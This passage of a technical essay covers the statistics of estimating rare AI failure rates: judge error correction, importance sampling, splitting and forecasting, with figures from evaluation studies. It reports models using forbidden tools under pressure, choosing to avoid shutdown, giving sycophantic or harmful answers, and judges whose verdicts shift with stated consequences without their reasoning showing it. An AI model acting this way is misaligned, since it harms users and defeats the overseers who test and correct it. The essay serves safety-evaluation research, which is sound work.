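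To measure how often groups fail, a tester has to run many groups that cannot communicate with each other. Splitting 1,200 agents into 60 separate groups of 20 would provide 60 trials, and if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate per group would be 4.9%. That bound would apply only to groups of about that size, because a larger group has more members who could start an attack and more who could join it. The tester also has to check that the groups were separate. According to noze, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

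## When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that testers know which trials ended in failure. But a person, a program or another language model has to judge each transcript, and these judges make mistakes. When failures are rare, a judge that labels 99.5% of trials correctly can still report several false failures for every real one.

### Why most flags are false

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a trial that really failed, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a trial that did not. The false-positive rate is therefore one minus the specificity.

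Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of trials, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 100,000 trials the model fails 100 times, and the judge catches 90 of those failures. It also flags 0.5% of the other 99,900 trials, or about 500. Of the 590 flags, 90 (about 15%) are correct, and the flag rate is nearly six times the true failure rate.

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here, because for every failure the judge could catch, there are 999 non-failures it could wrongly flag. Catching all 100 failures would increase the share of flags that are correct to only 17%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would increase it to 64%.

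Sensitivity matters more when the judge flags nothing. A missed failure looks like a clean trial, so the tester has to divide the zero-failure bound by the sensitivity. After 200 trials without a flag, the bound rises from 1.49% to 1.65% if the judge catches 90% of failures, and to nearly 3% if it catches half.

### Correcting the rate

The flag rate combines real failures and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

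Solving for the failure rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.5895%, so the top line is 0.0895%. Dividing by 0.895 recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate. When most flags are false, the result is a small difference between two larger numbers. A test of 1,000 trials produces 5.9 flags on average, five of them false. About 30% of such tests produce fewer than five flags, which makes the corrected rate negative.

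Running more trials makes the estimated flag rate more precise, but it doesn't remove the error from assuming the wrong specificity. If the tester assumes a specificity of 99.5% and the true value is 99.4%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the true value is 99.6%, the corrected rate falls just below zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction with an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. Testers measure the judge on a calibration set of trials that humans have also labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

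[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the flag rate in n judged trials, p is the failure rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ trials without a failure and m₁ with one. In simulations with a much weaker judge, intervals from the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

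For rare failures, the specificity term dominates. With 1,000 human-labelled trials that did not fail, that term alone gives the example judge's corrected rate a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, which is 2.5 times the failure rate. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the failure rate takes about 100,000 human labels. Without the judge, humans could reach the same precision by labelling about 16,000 trials.

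Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge beats human labels alone, given unlimited judged trials. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures has to be right about 99.9% of the time to do so. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. If the rate and the limit are both near 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate below about 0.07%. Feng and colleagues also warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and Lee and colleagues' interval uses the same kind of approximation.

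The correction remains valid if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. Testers can therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on failures collected elsewhere. But failures that people write for this purpose may be easier to spot than those a model produces, which would lead testers to overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

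Prediction-powered inference, an alternative, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled trials and adjusts it using the judge's labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a refined version was more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it gives a poor judge little weight. For the example judge, though, even unlimited judged trials would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 14%.

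### What label errors cost in power

Suppose pressure raises the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions. The flag rate then rises from 0.59% to 0.68%, so a doubling looks like an increase of 15%. Putting these flag rates into the two-proportion formula gives about 123,500 trials per condition, compared with about 23,500 for a perfect judge.

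| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of baseline flags that are real | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 23,500 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 26,100 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 64% | 35,800 |
| 100% | 99.5% | 17% | 102,000 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 15% | 123,500 |
| 90% | 99% | 8% | 222,000 |

Missing a tenth of the failures raises the number of trials needed by only 11%. Almost all the loss of power comes from false alarms, which add random variation to both counts but no information about the effect of pressure.

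### Reviewing the flags

In two-stage labelling, a sensitive automatic judge screens every trial, and humans then review every flag and a random sample of the rest. If the reviewers are accurate, they remove the false alarms, so the second row of the table applies instead of the fifth. The test then needs 26,100 trials per condition and only about 330 human reviews of flags across both conditions.

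The reviewers must be very accurate, though. In the earlier example with 100,000 trials, reviewers who wrongly confirmed 3% of the 500 false flags would add 15 false failures to the 90 real ones.

Reviewers check the random sample for failures that the screen missed. If they find none, the zero-failure bound applies to the unflagged trials. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of those trials are failures takes 2,995 reviews, as many as without a screen. Two-stage labelling therefore works well for finding failures and comparing conditions, but it does little to lower the upper bound on the total failure rate.

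With 2,995 of the 99,410 unflagged trials reviewed, each missed failure found in the sample stands for about 33 in the whole set.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used two-stage labelling on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They looked for users at risk of suicide or self-harm who received no crisis resources. A language model flagged 800 conversations, and psychologists reviewed the 344 that a separate safety classifier had not flagged. They found three failures, or 0.015% of all conversations. Halfway through, the team had to make the language model's screen less sensitive because it was producing more false alarms than the psychologists could review.

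Clinicians who could not see the automatic labels then reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000. Six involved a user at risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The upper bound on the failure rate from this sample is 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, so there could be dozens more failures than the three the audit found.

The judge flagged all six of these at-risk conversations, but with only six cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Using the lower limit, Stamatis and colleagues estimate that there were at most about 5.5 failures. That estimate assumes the judge detects Ash's failures as reliably as it detects other at-risk conversations. But both the judge and Ash could miss risk that a user expresses indirectly, in which case the judge would miss the same conversations that Ash handled badly.

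A low miss rate among unflagged items can also be misleading. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), annotators checked a classifier that flagged agents' posts for revealing personal details about their owners. They confirmed 77.2% of 600 flagged posts and found disclosures in 1.7% of unflagged ones. If a classifier with those figures flagged only 1% of all posts, it would miss about twice as many disclosures as it found.

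Reviewers can search the unflagged trials more efficiently by sampling suspicious ones more often and giving each a correspondingly smaller weight in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this approach to online content. It also recommends continually checking the labelling language model against human judgments, because the model's behaviour can drift.

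Another approach is to let the judge abstain when its confidence is low and send the case to a human. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a method to keep the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a chosen limit. That is the wrong quantity to control when failures are rare, because if 0.1% of trials fail, a judge that marks every trial as a pass has an error rate of only 0.1% even though it misses every failure.

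### Judges that react to the pressure

If a judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, its errors weaken the comparison but don't create a false effect. Pressure can make the rates differ, since the judge may be more likely to wrongly flag a transcript full of threats and deadlines.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% in both conditions, but the judge's specificity is 99.5% at baseline and 99.3% under pressure. If the tester corrects both flag rates with the baseline figures, the failure rate appears to rise from 0.1% to 0.32%. With about 27,000 trials per condition, a test would detect this false increase 80% of the time, and more trials would make it look more certain. An error in the other direction can hide a real effect. If specificity were 99.59% under pressure, a true doubling of the failure rate would leave the flag rate unchanged.

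Fiedler shows that applying the same correction to two groups can make a comparison less accurate when the judge's error rates differ between them. He compared two models' answers to biology questions, on which the first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

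Calibrating the judge separately in each condition is no easier when failures are rare. With the example judge, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 100,000 human-labelled trials in each condition, even if the judge scored unlimited trials. Having humans review the flagged trials takes far less labelling, but it cannot correct a difference in the judge's sensitivity between conditions. To correct that, the tester also needs humans to label random samples of unflagged trials from both conditions. Statistical models do not solve the problem either. The model Zhang and Martinez propose for measuring a treatment's effect assumes that the treatment does not change the judge's errors.

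*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a language model the consequences of its verdicts can change how it judges. Three models judged the same 1,520 responses, and only a note in their instructions varied. The note said either that low-scoring models would be retrained or shut down, or that high-scoring ones would be deployed to millions of people. The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses without a note and 23.3% with the note about deployment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

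The results were less consistent overall, with the flag rate falling in 46 of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, rising in 16 and staying the same in ten. Gupta and colleagues report that so many results in one direction would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Their calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but many share the same responses and baseline.

For rare failures, the effect on how the judge grades safe responses could matter most. One judge flagged 10% of the safe responses on one benchmark without a note and 7.3% with any of the three notes. If pressure reduced the example judge's false alarms by the same proportion, the flag rate would fall by 0.135 percentage points. A true doubling of the failure rate raises the flag rate by only 0.09 points, so the model would look safer under pressure even if its failure rate had doubled. However, Gupta and colleagues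 put the stakes in the judge's instructions and did not test whether a threat inside the transcript has the same effect.

### Why more judges help little

If two judges made independent errors, requiring both to flag a trial would almost eliminate false alarms. Two judges like the one in the example would both raise a false alarm in only 0.0025% of trials, and 97% of the trials they both flagged would be real failures.

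Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the effective-sample-size formula, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

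With that correlation, the two judges in the example would both raise a false alarm in about 0.2% of trials, and only 30% of the trials they both flagged would be real failures. These figures are rough, because Kohli's sentence pairs are often ambiguous even to people, and the errors of judges reading safety transcripts may be more or less correlated than those in Kohli's data. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

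Running the same judge several times removes only its random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two OpenAI models departed from their usual choice between two good answers 13.6% of the time. A majority of 11 runs was enough to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. But the 50-run majority is only the judge's most frequent choice, which can still be wrong.

### Hiding the condition from the judge

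The obvious remedy is to hide each trial's condition from the judge. The tester removes the pressure messages from each transcript, mixes the two conditions in random order, and leaves the purpose and consequences of the test out of the judge's instructions. The same precautions apply to human reviewers. Gupta and colleagues proposed blind evaluation but did not test it.

Removing the messages may not blind the judge, because the model's replies can also reveal the condition. For example, the sentence "given the deadline, I'll skip the approval step" reveals both the condition and the failure, so deleting it could remove evidence the judge needs. Testers can check the blinding by asking a judge to guess the condition from the edited transcripts. If the judge is right clearly more than half the time, the labels may still depend on the condition.

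Testers can also measure the bias by inserting the pressure message into baseline transcripts and having the judge label both versions. The model's behaviour is identical in each pair, so a consistent difference in the labels must come from the message. If the message raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, 10,000 pairs should produce about 20 extra flags, which McNemar's test would easily detect. But the inserted message may seem out of place, since the model never responds to it.

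A program can label some failures without any judgment. In a test like *PropensityBench*, it can check the log for calls to the forbidden tool, and the wording of a threat cannot affect the result. This works for actions that leave a clear record, but not for failures such as deception, which depend on the model's intent or knowledge.

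## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Even if every label is correct, plain sampling takes a very large number of trials to measure a low failure rate. When failures are rare, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by the true rate) is about 1 over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes a million trials at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and ten million at 1 in 100,000. The zero-failure bound takes far fewer trials, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate.

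Statisticians have methods for estimating the rates of rare events with far fewer trials than direct observation requires, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to language models. These methods all need fewer trials because they rely on assumptions about failures the tester has not seen.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. It has four steps.

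1. Choose an altered distribution of outputs in which failures are more common, for example by using an altered version of the model.
2. Draw n outputs from it and label each one as a failure or not.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

If the altered model produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any altered model that can produce every failure the original can. Language models suit the method because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output.

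The number of draws needed depends on f, the share of altered outputs that are failures, and c, the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean:

draws = [(1 + c²)/f − 1] / (relative error)²

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the altered model fails in 10% of draws, and every failure has the same weight, which is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. Then c is zero, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes (10 − 1)/0.01, or 900 draws, instead of a million. A single draw would be enough if the altered model failed every time with equal weights, but each weight would then equal the failure rate, so the tester would need to know that rate already to build such a model.

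In practice the weights are unequal, and this can eliminate most of the saving. Suppose the original model has two types of failure, A and B, which are equally common, but the altered model produces A in 9.9% of draws and B in 0.1%. Each B failure has about 100 times the weight of an A failure, so the estimate jumps whenever one appears. The tester needs about 25,000 draws instead of 900.

If the altered model produces B in only 0.001% of draws, less often than the original does, the tester needs 2.5 million draws, more than plain sampling would need. The tester may also miss the problem, because a run of 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing no B failures. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only about 10%.

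### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. To measure how much a single answer can miss, they first gave each model 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without trying to trick it into complying. For each request, they collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, plus 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

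| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74.0%, but one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request, so most of its answers could still have been harmless. A test with one answer per request can make two models look equally safe when they are not. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

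These counts are very sensitive to errors by the judge, a small language model trained for this benchmark. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of safe answers, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would have at least one flag in 10,000 answers. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge seldom flags plain refusals. It may make more mistakes on partly helpful answers, which other models may give more often.

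Angell and colleagues then built altered versions of each model that gave harmful answers more often. To keep the weights from becoming too unequal, they blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and could switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They tried many settings on a tenth of the requests, chose the one that came closest to the ideal distribution and used it for every request.

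The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is far below the factor of about 1,100 in the ideal example, as one would expect with unequal weights.

They also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

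The comparison with plain sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average. Even ten failures would leave a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the rate. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures, which biases the comparison at low rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of showing a failure in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high. One of their estimates for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check.

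Small changes in wording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Another language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but fresh samples confirmed that much of it was real. For a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

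The method requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the model and to calculate probabilities. Outside testers therefore can't use it on most commercial models, although the developers of those models can. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

Long agent runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of one factor per step. Suppose the factors are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each step then multiplies the draws needed by about 1.09, so 50 steps multiply them by 74 and 200 steps by about 30 million. Replies from users and tools don't add to this problem, because they are equally likely under both models given the same conversation so far. Switching back to the original model after a few steps limits the growth, but then the altered model can make failures more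 likely only through those early steps.

### Concentrating trials where failures cluster

A tester can also change the distribution of inputs instead of the model. The weights then depend only on how likely the tester was to choose each input, so the method works on models whose probabilities are hidden.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this approach on school arithmetic problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on these versions, and counted a failure when the majority vote over several attempts gave a wrong answer.

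The failures were concentrated. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions where one of the fractions was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such clusters. The algorithm starts by drawing every version equally often. After each round, it makes the names and numbers from the versions the model got wrong more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, importance sampling estimates the failure rate over all versions, weighting each failure by the original chance of drawing that version divided by the new chance.

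The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a majority of 16 votes. With four votes on the same problem, there was almost no saving. The number of votes matters because majority voting removes random mistakes and leaves those the model makes consistently. For other models and problems, the savings ranged from nothing to a factor of about 17. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since they come from the settings that turned out best.

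Dividing trials unevenly between inputs greatly reduces the number needed only when failures are extremely concentrated. Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.01%, and 1% of inputs, which the tester can identify, account for 80% of the failures. Even the best division of trials between those inputs and the rest reduces the total by a factor of only 3.5, because the other 20% of failures are as hard to measure as before. If the same 1% of inputs account for 99% of failures, the factor is about 25. On the juggling problem, the reduction for gpt-oss-20b was at most a factor of 5.4.

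The algorithm also has to find some failures before it can learn from them. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a round of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none, and the algorithm then leaves the distribution unchanged. It may also concentrate on the first cluster of failures it finds and undersample others. As a precaution, Kim and colleagues drew between 10% and 50% of inputs from the original distribution. If 10% of inputs come from that distribution, the method needs at most about ten times as many trials as plain sampling, however badly it chooses the rest.

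The method relies on failures following a pattern that the algorithm can describe. Arithmetic templates suit it because each version is a short list of names and numbers. Realistic workplace scenarios have no such list unless the tester builds them from interchangeable parts, such as the kind of task, the tool and the deadline. The learned distribution also treats each part separately, so it can only roughly represent failures that need a particular combination of parts. People usually act on a single answer, not the majority answer from 16, so they still face the random mistakes that voting removes.

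### Choosing which prompts to run again

Sometimes the aim is to find prompts that can fail so that developers can fix the problem, rather than to estimate a rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on two small models, first five times each and then another 150 times each.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall failure rate was nearly the same in the short test (7.50%) and the long one (7.54%), but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first five runs, 790 failed in later runs. Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to measure the overall rate, but not to identify which prompts could fail.

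Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five runs to use a prompt's wording and meaning to predict how likely it was to fail. They scored each prompt with a version of the program that had not been trained on that prompt's results, then used the scores to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed later for Qwen and 18.7% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B.

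For Qwen, running only the top tenth of prompts takes about 74,000 runs instead of 738,000 and finds 201 failing prompts, compared with about 79 for a random tenth. A much simpler rule, which ranked each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well, putting 24% of the later failures in the top tenth.

Some of these failures may be labelling errors. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and the human rejected about a fifth of the judge's failure labels. Over 150 runs per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe answers would flag 14% of prompts at least once, even if every answer were safe.

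The ranking works only if new failures resemble ones already seen. Three-quarters of Qwen's later failures ranked outside the top tenth, and a completely new kind of failure could rank anywhere. The failure rate among the selected prompts also isn't a direct estimate of the overall rate, because the tester chose them for being risky. To estimate the overall rate while still favoring risky prompts, the tester could select prompts at random, giving higher-ranked ones a greater chance, and weight the results as in importance sampling.

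### Building a rare probability from commoner ones

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure, for example, may require six stages, each with a 10% chance of following the one before. In the ideal case, estimating the overall probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 trials at each stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

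The tester needs a score that measures how close each trial came to failing. After a first set of trials, the tester sets a threshold that only the top-scoring tenth exceed, discards the rest, and copies the trials that remain to restore the original number. The tester then varies the copies at random, in a way that preserves the original distribution above the threshold, and raises the threshold again. The process ends when the threshold reaches the score that counts as a failure. Multiplying together the shares of trials kept at each stage estimates the failure rate.

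*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a version of this method on very small language models with one to four layers. It estimated how often random input would make a model output one particular token next. The true rates lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and an earlier study had measured them with about 4.3 billion runs for each type of input. At the lowest rate, that many runs would produce only about four events.

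Text is hard to vary in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu varied the model's activations, the numbers it calculates just before choosing a token. Their score was the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor.

Splitting was compared with importance sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs. These methods often found none for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Another method tested, which recombines parts of observed activations, avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high.

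The best method depended on how much each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimated did better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that method, since an underestimate could lead them to release an unsafe one.

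Splitting works only if failures develop through intermediate stages that the score can detect. Parulekar and Liu's version also requires access to the model's internals and a formula that approximates how its activations vary. If the formula is wrong in the tail, the estimate will be wrong, and some of the activations the method explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu present their results as evidence about small models under controlled conditions, not about harmful behaviour in deployed models.

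In principle, splitting could suit long agent runs better than importance sampling does. A tester could save the state of each run, pick those that had gone furthest towards a forbidden action, and continue each several times. This would need no model probabilities, and the agent's randomness would make the copies differ. But an agent that deletes a database with one unexpected command passes through no intermediate stages, so splitting would be no better than plain sampling at finding that failure.

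### Forecasting from a test to deployment

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled response to it contains the failure. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to predict the highest elicitation probability among the prompts in a deployment much larger than the test. A test prompt that has never produced a failure can still contribute to the forecast, because it may have a measurable elicitation probability of, say, 1 in 100,000.

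They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. For a wide range of distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums and other extremes) predicts that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts with at least this score) = a × score + b

In a test of 1,000 prompts, that share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, which gives a and b. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the score where the share is 1/n and convert that score back into a probability.

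Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 prompts gives an elicitation probability of 0.001% at a share of 1 in 100 and 0.01% at a share of 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −11.5 to −9.2, so its magnitude shrinks by a fifth. Because the line is straight, the magnitude shrinks by another fifth with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
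|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% |
| 1 million | 0.90% |

The result is sensitive to the slope, which is based on only ten prompts. The forecast for a million prompts would be 0.12% if the logarithm shrank by 10% at each step instead of 20%, and 4.2% if it shrank by 30%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten.

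The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were small in absolute terms, averaging less than 2 percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one particular sentence. Calculating the probability of that sentence takes little compute, but it understates the true risk because it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked whether they contained a key word. They correctly forecast 75% of the time when the worst prompt would produce the key word in more than half of its answers. Sampling each prompt hundreds of times takes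 a lot of compute, so they suggested reducing it with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed.

Risk comes from more than the worst prompt, because small probabilities of failure add up over many prompts. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, and found that it can be high even when the probability for each prompt is low.

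The forecast depends on the tail keeping its shape beyond the largest test. Suppose that, in the example above, 1 prompt in 100,000 is of a different type that causes a failure half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the fitted line would still predict a failure probability of 0.90% for the worst of a million prompts. In fact, about ten of the million would have a failure probability of 50%. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion daily queries requires six.

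They also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. It would also fail if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

Angell and colleagues later tested a related forecast using 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests. They measured elicitation probabilities for a random 30% of them and predicted the chance that the worst of n prompts from the other 70% would exceed a given level:

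chance = 1 − (share of measured prompts at or below that level)^n

The predictions were accurate, but this was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. The formula uses the measured probabilities directly and does not extend a line beyond them, so it assigns zero probability to a new prompt being worse than the worst one measured. The second group was also only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, nearly every original request had rewordings in both. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new rewordings of requests already measured, but it does not show whether the method works for new requests.

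### Comparing pressure with the baseline

None of these five studies compares a pressure condition with a baseline. Angell and colleagues come closest by measuring how rewording a request changes the failure rate, but their rewordings add no threat, deadline or reward. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Those prompts varied the model's job and personality, not the pressure on it. Broadwater and Broadwater ran a small comparison with and without a safety instruction, but it had too few failures to support firm conclusions.

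Importance sampling could in principle save many trials. Suppose pressure doubles the failure rate of one scenario from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs about 235,000 trials per condition to detect this with 80% power. Importance sampling needs about 300 draws per condition in the ideal case, with failures in 10% of draws and equal weights in both conditions. With the savings Angell and colleagues achieved, it would need about 12,000 to 24,000. Importance sampling reduces only the variation between runs of the same scenario, so testers should use the trials it saves to cover more scenarios.

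Missing a type of failure is also more damaging when comparing two conditions. Suppose the baseline has only type A failures, and pressure doubles the failure rate by adding an equal number of type B. If the tester built the altered model using baseline prompts and it almost never produces type B, the estimated rate will be about the same in both conditions. Pressure will appear to have no effect, and more draws will make this conclusion look more certain. Using baseline failures to decide where to concentrate trials has the same weakness.

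Testers can reduce this risk by choosing the altered distribution separately for each condition and by keeping part of the budget for plain sampling under pressure. The plain runs would reveal the problem if they produced a type of failure that the altered distribution rarely produces. But 10,000 plain runs have only a 63% chance of showing a missed type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and a 10% chance if it occurs once in 100,000.

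## What published pressure tests have measured

Most published pressure tests count failures common enough to measure by plain sampling. Their weak point is usually the comparison, either because the two conditions differ in something besides the pressure or because the percentages are based on only a few scenarios.

### Large effects and extra chances to fail

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models on 979 scenarios in which only the forbidden tool worked. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rates, 2.2% and 10.5%.

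An increase as large as o3's is easy to detect, requiring only about 130 independent trials per condition by the two-proportion formula. The scenarios are not fully independent, because they share 32 simulated workplaces, with about 31 scenarios in each. But the 979 scenarios would give less information than 130 independent trials only if the correlation within a workplace exceeded about 0.2. Sehwag and colleagues also ran every scenario with each of six kinds of pressure and repeated the whole test three times.

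The reported rate for o3 under pressure is 10.5% ± 0.6. The 0.6 is the standard deviation across three repetitions of the same scenarios, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, this uncertainty could add a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is still small compared with a rise of 8.3 points.

Chance therefore doesn't explain the rise, but some of it may come from the extra opportunities to fail that models had under pressure. Without pressure, a model had one block of up to 12 turns to use the forbidden tool. With pressure, it had the same block followed by 12 more blocks, each opening with a stronger message. A single use in any block counted as a failure. Giving up on the task is a safe response, but a model that did so went straight on to the next message.

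If a model's chance of failing in each scenario stayed the same from block to block, 13 blocks could raise its overall failure rate from p to as much as 1 − (1 − p)^13. The table compares this limit with the results.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Most that 13 blocks could produce at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
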